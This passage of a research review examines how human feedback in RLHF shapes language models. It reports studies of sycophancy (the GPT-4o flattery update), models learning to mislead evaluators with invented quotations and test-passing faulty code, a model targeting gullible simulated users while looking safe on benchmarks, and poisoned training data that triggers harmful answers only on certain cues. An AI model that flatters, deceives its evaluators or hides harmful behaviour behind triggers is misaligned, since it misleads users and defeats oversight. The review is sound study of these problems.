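Raters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and in HH-RLHF it is much stronger when agreement is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and where voters strongly favoured answers that agreed with invalid moral claims. Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, shows almost no preference either way.

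A model could still learn sycophancy from correct labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will properly reward agreement, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Perfectly attentive raters would not prevent this, because the labels are already correct.

Some sycophancy also comes from outside the preference labels. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without further training.

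A sycophantic model can look inconsistent even though it has a stable habit of going along with the user's apparent opinion. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, a model correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then switched to India when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

### How training enlarges a small preference

A reward model's slight preference for agreement can become a strong habit in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a question in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the ideal policy described at the start, training changes the share of endorsing answers by

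Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

Here r and Z are the reward and the constant from that policy's formula. (Shapira and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger value in their paper means stronger optimisation.) When endorsing answers tend to carry more of the exponential weight than correcting ones, the covariance, Cov, is positive and sycophancy increases.

For example, suppose the starting model endorses the user's mistake 30% of the time, and every endorsing answer scores half a point more than every correction. A reward model would learn a half-point lead if 62% of raters preferred the endorsement. Training raises the rate of endorsement to 41% with β = 1 and to 98% with β = 0.1.

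Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap back to the labels. Only pairs that set an endorsing answer against a correcting one matter here. If P is the share of raters who prefer the endorsement in such a pair, the average score gap is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices and labels are unlimited, a positive B means the reward model scores endorsements higher on average. Gentle optimisation then makes the policy more sycophantic. Under strong optimisation, the averages matter less because a few answers with very high scores can dominate.

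B depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer over the other, as well as on how many pairs go each way. Suppose raters compare one endorsing answer with ten corrections. The endorsement gets 56% of the labels against each of nine corrections, but only 5% against the tenth, which is a superb explanation. B is then about −0.08, so the corrections score higher on average even though most labels favored the endorsement in nine of the ten comparisons.

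Random errors can change the sign of B. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the nine narrow wins from 56% to 53% and raises the heavy defeat from 5% to 27.5%. B rises from below zero to about +0.01, because random errors shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. This value is tiny, and a strongly optimised policy would still find the superb explanation. But random errors can tip an average towards agreement when the case for correction rests on a few pairs about which raters feel strongly.

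Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score sycophantic answers higher than accurate ones. They added a false belief to each factual question, then generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it. Under public reward models, the endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting answers did on the rest. Best-of-N selection made answers more sycophantic where endorsing answers scored higher and less sycophantic elsewhere, as the theory predicts.

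The researchers suggest that raters might favour an endorsement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, people who rate answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic models than independent raters. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this prediction, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

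In a well-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A fuller account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, described a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the problem.

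The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). A small preference for flattery can evidently stay hidden while another part of training counteracts it.

A quick thumbs-up isn't necessarily careless. A paid rater is supposed to judge whether an answer is good, whereas a ChatGPT user who clicks the button is reacting to their own conversation and hasn't been asked to check anything. That user can read every word of a flattering answer, enjoy it and sincerely click thumbs-up. The episode is therefore weak evidence about tired or inattentive raters, though it does suggest what can happen when feedback of any kind favours agreement.

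It also shows how testing can miss the same preference. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers found that the model seemed slightly "off", but the company decided to release it because trials with users had gone well. OpenAI says the measures it uses in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial as well.

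### More persuasive, but no more correct

If people approve of answers that merely look right, RLHF might teach a model to produce them. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In one, Llama 2 read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

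For the passage questions, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on judgments from people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

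They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question about a passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had written each answer. The last column of the table covers only questions that both models got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
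|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators were as diligent after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more mistakes after RLHF.

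RLHF changed the model's answers in ways that probably made errors harder to catch. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more coherent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to spot.

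The time limits applied only to the people who judged the finished models, so the experiment didn't test labels from hurried raters. The programming reward comes closest to such a test, because it used a known shortcut as the training signal. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

A later critique by researchers who wanted to build on this work and examined its code casts serious doubt on the passage results. During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, too little to answer most of the questions. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. When the critics repeated the training, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Because the model usually lacked the information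 to find the right answer and the reward models couldn't check it, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

The critics then reran the passage task with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was considerably lower than with full passages, but it did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the older model or the lack of written reasoning probably contributed. For programming, they found that the training setup cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, a less severe fault, and they did not rerun that task. They didn't repeat any of the human evaluations either.

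In a published reply, the original researchers said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The critics answered that the paper didn't mention these choices and presented its setup as standard practice.

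The reply is somewhat persuasive about raters, because a reward model that never saw the passage resembles a rater who didn't read it. But a hurried rater doesn't prevent the policy from reading the passage. The experiment shortened the text for both models, so it couldn't show whether the policy would have learned to answer correctly despite poor feedback. These particular models did lead real people to accept more wrong answers, but the increase isn't a good estimate of what careless raters would cause in ordinary RLHF. Even so, the critics accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

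### Distress as a possible shared cause

The shortcuts so far depend on what an answer looks like. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that the rater's own condition could also push labels in one direction. Some raters spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or suicide. The untested hypothesis is that sustained distress makes them favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that move sooner to practical help.

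Their averaging formula is simple:

p̄ = p₀ + f · δ

Here p₀ is the probability that an undistressed rater prefers the comforting answer, f is the share of labels that distressed raters supply, and δ is how much distress changes that probability. If p₀ is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the comforting answer gets 53% of the labels. With β = 0.1 and answers that start out equally probable, the ideal policy would then give the comforting answer 77% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of f and δ only as illustrations.

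The formula also applies to the example at the beginning of this section. If a hurried rater clicks randomly, their chance of choosing the accurate answer falls from 70% to 50%, so δ is −20 points and the average falls to 64%. If they always choose the longer, wrong answer, their chance falls to 0%, so δ is −70 points and the average falls to 49%.

Raters who work for the same company on the same material may become distressed together. This would make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests, though it wouldn't change the average shift. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a modest correlation of 0.1. Together, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among RLHF raters.

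Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label unsafe material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, and none that distress has changed their choices.

If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for unconditional comfort should grow with the amount of distressing material the rater has seen. If the preference did not grow after researchers controlled for changes in topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis would lose much of its support. Only the companies that employ raters have the records needed for this test. Outsiders could check whether a finished model is unusually comforting on painful subjects, but its developers may have designed it that way. A controlled study could compare ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions, though it would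 need ethical review because it might harm the raters.

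## Whether inconsistent feedback makes a model's behaviour inconsistent

A model that omits the kidney warning every time is wrong but consistent. The loss of quality from random error and the stable traits from shared error are therefore different problems from inconsistent behaviour. Raters' inconsistency affects the model's behaviour only if it persists through training, which fits one set of scores to everyone's labels and then pushes the policy towards the highest scores. This could happen if careless labels weaken the reward so much that chance decides more of the answers, if the errors correlate with something the model can detect in the prompt, or if raters apply conflicting standards.

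### A weaker reward leaves more to chance

In the earlier example, 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and flipping 10% of the labels shrinks the score gap from 2.20 to 1.52. If the two answers start out equally probable and β is 1, the ideal policy gives A 90% of the time without the flips and 82% with them. The flips therefore make the model less consistent in this case, as the probability that it gives the same answer when asked twice falls from 82% to 70%.

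With β = 0.1, the policy gives A almost every time with or without the flips, so the inherited inconsistency disappears. This value is closer to normal practice. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1 in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

Rater errors reduce consistency more when raters are closely divided between two answers. If 60% of raters prefer A, β is 0.1 and nobody errs, the model gives the same answer to two repeats of the question about 97% of the time. A flip rate of 25% lowers this to 79%. At β = 0.01, this difference disappears.

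Slocum and colleagues liken the effect of a low β to a majority vote, which removes random error along with any real minority view. They tried to undo this effect by splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the policy near its starting point and one that preserves variety, so that a developer can bring the policy closer to the actual split among raters. The method worked best at intermediate settings, and quality began to fall as the policy became more varied. They suggest that label errors may be one reason, since they trained on HH-RLHF, where raters often disagree. If they are right, a policy that matches its raters more closely also copies more of their mistakes, but they did not test this by varying the amount of error.

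A majority vote also settles ties arbitrarily. Suppose raters are indifferent between two answers and a developer collects 1,000 labels on the pair. Chance alone will produce a split of 51 to 49 or wider more than half the time. With β = 0.01, the ideal policy turns a 51 to 49 split into 98 to 2, so the model gives one answer almost every time even though only random error put it ahead. Another developer with different raters could end up with a model that gives the other answer just as reliably. The two models would then be inconsistent with each other, although each would be consistent on its own.

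A weak penalty makes a model's answers to any one wording steadier, but it can make the model less consistent across wordings. Suppose answer A should lead answer B by 0.41 points, but irrelevant details of the question's wording can shift that lead by up to 0.3 in either direction. With clean labels, A stays ahead under every wording. With a quarter of the labels flipped, its lead shrinks to 0.20, which is small enough for some wordings to put B ahead. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the ideal policy then gives A 99% of the time under the most favourable wording and 27% under the least favourable. With a stronger penalty (β = 1), it gives A 62% and 48% of the time, respectively.

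This example assumes that flipped labels shrink the lead but not the effect of wording. That is plausible, given that reliance on length grew as Wu swapped more labels, though nobody seems to have tested it for wording.

### Reward models that confuse similar questions

Some evidence suggests that reward models respond poorly to differences in what questions ask. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a test from pairs of questions that look alike but need different answers. For example, one question asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). The pairs came from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing.

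In one part of the test, the reward model receives a question with each of the two answers and should score the matching answer higher. In the other, it receives one answer with each of the two questions and should score the matching question higher. Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, on human preferences from the four datasets. These models averaged 53.6% correct on the first part and 49.4% on the second. Guessing would give 50% on either part. Three of the researchers judged 100 examples by majority vote and got 82.8% and 81.7% right.

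The reward models still picked the preferred answer 75.6% of the time on ordinary pairs of answers from the same datasets. They had apparently learned what a good answer tends to look like, but not which of two good answers belonged to the question. Standard training does little to teach them to match answers to questions, because it compares a better and a worse answer to one question and never compares two questions.

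Shen and colleagues then examined whether the fault carries over to the policy. They trained two policies on Stack Exchange questions, one with a standard reward model and the other with a reward model that had extra training on examples in the test's format. This extra training raised the reward models' average test scores to 64.2% and 62.9%, but the researchers call the improvement unfair because the models had practised the format. Human judges rated the two policies' answers to 500 questions, giving 0 for no, 50 for partly or unsure, and 100 for yes.

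| Reward model | Relevant | Useful | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| With contrast examples | 92.2 | 57.8 | 50.0 |

Usefulness rose by about 7 points, and the other two scores hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, the average rose from 3.44 to 3.89 for single questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 for longer conversations.

So a reward model that confuses similar questions seems to produce a less useful policy. But the researchers improved the reward model by adding contrast examples, not by finding better raters. Careful raters working in the usual format might not have fixed the confusion, because their labels still would not have required the reward model to distinguish similar questions.

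The experiment also measured usefulness, not behavioural consistency. It didn't test whether either policy gave consistent answers when a question was repeated or reworded. In one published example, the policy with the standard reward model contradicted itself. Asked whether "lemonade" is countable, it said the word can't refer to a single glass, then recommended ordering "a lemonade with my meal". The other policy explained that both uses exist. But this is only one question, and the researchers chose which example to publish.

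Consistency in this test's sense can even conflict with consistency across rewordings. A reward model that scored every answer only by its length would get about half of the first part right, yet it would give an answer exactly the same score however someone reworded the question. Near-chance results therefore show that a reward model is insensitive to differences that matter, not that it is erratic.

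### Errors that follow a cue in the prompt

Averaging can hide a great deal of inconsistency in the labels if the model cannot distinguish good labels from bad ones. But when the prompt contains a clue to a label's quality, the model can learn both kinds of behaviour and switch between them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, such as abusing drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", rewarded encouragement. The prompt described each user's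 character, and the gameable users came across as gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues point out that this behaviour earns the most reward, since treating everyone the same would disappoint one group or the other. The exact clue hardly mattered, as the model learned to single out the gameable users even when their descriptions no longer called them gullible.

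The change didn't show up in overall averages. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users did no worse than before this training. Adding safety data reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when examples from HH-RLHF and a second safety dataset made up three quarters of the training data. The safety data did improve the results on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

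None of these simulated users was inattentive. Each group reliably rewarded what it liked, and the feedback was inconsistent only because the groups liked different things. Paid raters also differ from users, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn only what works on average across all raters, not how to exploit one careless person. The main exception is when raters hold the conversation with the model themselves, as some did for HH-RLHF, because their messages may reveal something about them.

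With paid raters, the more likely clue is the question. Raters may well take less care over long technical questions or topics they can't check. In the earlier example, careful raters choose the accurate answer 70% of the time, and a shortcut lowers its share of the labels to 49%. Suppose they use the shortcut only on questions about medicines. With β = 0.1 and answers that start out equally probable, the ideal policy gives the accurate answer 99.98% of the time on other topics and 40% of the time on medicines. Nobody has run this experiment with human raters, but the effect requires only a reward model that can recognise questions about medicines.

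Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that diluting bad data with good data can confine the bad behaviour to certain prompts instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no malicious or harmful answers to general remarks such as "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the road trip became a *fishing* trip. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time, but it gave none when the question didn't mention the industry.

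A second experiment trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful chat and programming answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. Even when the flawed programs made up 90% of the data, the model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But a version trained with 20% flawed programs gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt told it to write its answer as a piece of text inside a Python program. Training on a further 10,000 examples of good chat did not fully repair the model, as prompts that resembled code could still bring out the bad behaviour.

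Dubiński and colleagues trained their models to imitate example answers rather than to satisfy preference labels, and they deliberately made the bad examples malicious, which is very different from a rater skimming an answer about ibuprofen. Still, their results show that the proportion of bad data does not reliably predict its effect. A small amount can change a model's behaviour if the prompts it applies to share a pattern the model can detect, and an ordinary test may miss the change completely.

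The same thing can happen by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines how developers assemble training data from many sources, each with its own purpose and format. The model then learns coincidences in the mixture as rules, such as refusing when a question is phrased a certain way. One unwanted behaviour was contradicting users who stated a true fact. The researchers reduced it by removing examples in which the model rejects false statements, or by adding examples in which it accepts true ones. Every example could have been correct. The fault lay in which situations the data covered, so more attentive raters would not have found anything to fix.

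### Raters who apply different standards

Two careful raters can give opposite labels if one is looking for a helpful answer and the other for a safe one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from what the reward model receives. The rater's identity and instructions are hidden context. Anything that makes a rater score the same reply differently on two occasions would also count, including the day of the week if it affects their choices.

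They proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by a voting rule known as the Borda count. In their version, the Borda count of an answer a is the average probability that it beats another answer b:

BC(a) = average over all b of P(a rater prefers a to b)

The proof assumes unlimited labels and gives every pair of answers the same chance of coming up for comparison.

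Suppose a model could respond to the ibuprofen question with a direct answer, a cautious answer full of caveats, or a refusal. Sixty percent of the raters judge by usefulness and rank the three in that order. The other 40% judge by safety and prefer the cautious answer, then the refusal, then the direct answer. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against direct | Against cautious | Against refusal | Average |
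|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The direct answer beats both alternatives, but the cautious answer has the highest average because everyone prefers it to the refusal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a well-known weakness of the Borda count: an option can lose under it despite winning every head-to-head contest. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures puts the cautious answer about 0.31 points above the direct one. If all three answers start equally likely and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gives the cautious answer about 95% of the time.

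So two conflicting standards have produced a model that nearly always does the same thing, although it is not what most raters wanted. Including the refusal changed the result, even though the model will almost never refuse. If raters had compared only the other two answers, the direct one would have won, and the ideal policy would have given it 98% of the time. The result therefore depends on which answers are compared. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers that changes during training.

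Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the reward model still ranks answers by their average value to raters if hidden context disturbs each answer's value independently and with the same probability distribution, given a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Passing moods that have nothing to do with the answers roughly fit this description, which supports the view that random error averages out.

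The guarantee fails when some people care much more than others. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them, so no method that relies only on comparisons can always recover the average benefit. The chatbot's behaviour is still consistent, since it reliably leaves the grant out.

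Mixing standards can also make behaviour depend on how someone phrases a request. In one part of the HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. The one trained only on harmlessness did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers. The one trained on both parts scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the prompts.

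Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against safety. The combined reward model favoured safety on about three quarters of these prompts and helpfulness on the rest, so a policy trained on it might refuse a dangerous request in one form and grant it in another. This is an inference, because the researchers did not train such a policy. The raters had followed their instructions, and the conflict came from combining labels made under two sets of instructions without recording which set applied to each label.

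The circular choices that Chawla and colleagues found could arise even if every rater had the same standard. Choosing between A and B and choosing between B and C are separate questions for a policy, and the reward model scores the answers to each separately. Nothing in the usual training forces those choices to agree. Chawla and colleagues proved that no single ranking could account for the circular choices, whatever formula linked scores to choices, but this doesn't show that the raters had conflicting standards.

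### Written rules that contradict each other

Developers now write long documents describing how their models should behave, partly so that everyone giving feedback applies the same standard. That won't help if the document contradicts itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. On more than 70,000 of the requests, the models differed substantially in which value they favoured.

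They then used three AI judges to check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. All five models broke the rules on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of the requests on which their answers differed most. Some of those cases exposed contradictions in the rules. One rule requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information, so when a request might be legitimate research, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule.

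Although each judge had the complete rules, any two of them reached the same verdict only 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a home science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted an answer that left both out, because everything in it was true, while another decided that the omissions broke the rule about factual accuracy. The researchers examined such disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules, not to oversights. Human raters with the same document would presumably produce conflicting labels too, however long they had to read it.

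This is good evidence that unclear rules can produce conflicting feedback, but we can learn little from it about inconsistency within a single model. Zhang and colleagues compared different models, each of which might give the same answer every time. Models can even behave uniformly under contradictory rules. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which followed the rules about accuracy but broke the rules about presenting any point of view on request.

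### Training usually makes answers more alike

Most of the evidence suggests that a model's answers become less varied during training, whereas one would expect them to become more varied if inconsistent feedback generally produced erratic models. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for a short story about a doctor, and then for another, it named the doctor Amelia in both. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes such narrowing to the goal of maximising reward.

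Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the narrowing stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published the versions from each stage of training. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks, and software measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version learns to reason at length before it answers, while the "Instruct" version answers directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

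| Version | Imitating example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost about two thirds of their variety. The largest loss in each came when the model learned to imitate example answers, not during preference training. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, without imitation or DPO, kept 93% of their variety. Think's loss of variety probably has more to do with its examples, which came from only two other models, than with preferences. The preference data also included pairs that GPT had judged, so these figures don't isolate the effect of human raters.

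Some of the lost variety had consisted of wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 56% at the first attempt and Think solved 93%, so there were fewer wrong answers to add variety. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that the narrowing that remained among correct answers alone was 83% of the total on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

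Answers can become more similar without becoming more consistent, though. On PRISM's prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety in meaning by the main measure. On a second measure, of whether two texts contradict each other, its answers still showed more contradiction than agreement. The model repeated its style and subject but changed its position. The researchers say they cannot tell whether this reflects a real range of views or incoherence. Instruct's answers converged in style, subject and position.

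Narrowing does not always occur, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give more varied answers than those in the target data, depending on the model and the dataset. Further training on example answers brought the variety closer to the target, whether it had been too low or too high. The authors still accept earlier findings that preference training itself tends to reduce variety.

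### Consistency when the wording changes

*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) scored large models on how consistently they answered reworded prompts, and the scores ranged from 0.50 to a perfect 1.00. The same models did about equally well on abstract reasoning, so general ability does not explain the difference. Their resistance to a user's false claims varied even more, from 0.25 for Grok-4 to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1. The models differed this much even though all of them had gone through extensive training on feedback.

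Older models could be extremely sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test of Llama-2-70B-chat in which the worst wording scored 9% and the best scored 45 percentage points higher. It also describes a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which rewording the instructions changed which model came out ahead. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about current models.

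Even when a question is repeated word for word, a model with little to go on can change its answer. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) asked several models two-option questions about invented words, three times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 32% to 36% of the items, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and people rarely ask about invented words. But the result fits the arithmetic above, in which chance has the most influence when training has left almost no difference between the options.

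It is unclear how much training contributes to a model's sensitivity to wording. According to *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that training on instructions raises a model's average performance but leaves most of its sensitivity in place. That would suggest that much of the sensitivity exists before any rater sees an answer. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) notes that other researchers have linked this kind of training to lower sensitivity, but that most studies compare different models instead of testing one model before and after training. A model may be steadier because of its size or the text it first learned from.

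*RoParQ* (2025) tested models on reworded versions of standard exam questions and found that larger models were generally more consistent, although gaps remained. The researchers then trained smaller models specifically to handle rewordings, and these became as consistent as much larger ones. At least some inconsistency across wordings therefore comes from a lack of training on rewordings, which raters can't fix by labelling a single wording more carefully.

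## What changes when raters are selected, checked, paid for care or replaced by AI

Two OpenAI projects, a year apart, come closest to directly testing whether more careful raters produce a better model. The teams overlapped, and both trained models to summarise text.

### Two attempts to teach summarising

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, hired raters through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The raters saw four summaries of each text and picked the best. After training on about 60,000 labels each for Reddit posts and news articles, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

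Raters preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they liked the first three sentences of the source, copied unchanged, slightly more than the resulting summaries.

The advantage of copying is that a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 and 29 of the copying models' summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from models that had learned by imitating human-written summaries. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But the penalty for inaccuracy doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that raters took a shortcut by mainly checking whether a summary copied its source, which they could see very quickly. If they are right, the shortcut gave the models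 a stable habit that the researchers didn't want, rather than making them erratic.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) managed their raters much more closely. During paid training, candidates sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept candidates who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. They paid raters by the hour, answered questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements in video calls. They also included one kind of comparison in most batches to check whether the raters' standards were drifting, and found little change.

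The table compares agreement on Reddit posts in the two projects. Two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two, so the last two rows convert the percentages to a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries to choose from | 4 | 2 |
| Researchers agreed with each other | 61% | 73% |
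| Raters agreed with researchers | 38% or 46% | 77% |
| Researchers with each other, rescaled | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Raters with researchers, rescaled | 0.17 or 0.28 | 0.54 |

(The 2019 paper gives 46% in its main text and 38% in its appendix.)

On the common scale, the researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects, so the judgments were probably about equally hard. But the raters' agreement with the researchers rose sharply. The 77% comes from pairs of summaries by a single model. The estimate for all the training data is 73%, so raters still agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Selection, training and supervision together very probably produced labels closer to what the researchers wanted.

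It is less clear how much the better labels improved the model, because the second project changed many other things. Its models had up to 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 774 million in the first project. It trained only on Reddit posts, partly because copying the opening of a news article already makes a strong summary. It also changed details of the reinforcement learning. It used about 65,000 labels, a similar number to the first project, so quantity doesn't explain the difference.

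The model that reinforcement learning starts from may matter most. Stiennon and colleagues started from one that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried this, with less closely supervised raters, and their models copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news. The raters still preferred the copying models in 80% and 74% of comparisons, respectively. The penalty for moving away from the starting model presumably kept the policy from satisfying that preference. Much of the fall in copying could therefore have happened without better raters.

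The models' popularity with raters can't settle the question either. People preferred the best 2020 model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length, far below the 2019 model's 96% on Reddit posts. But raters who reward copying in training will reward it again in the final evaluation, and Ziegler and colleagues called it perilous to use the same people for both. The 2020 score is more believable because the researchers agreed with the raters' evaluations 73% of the time.

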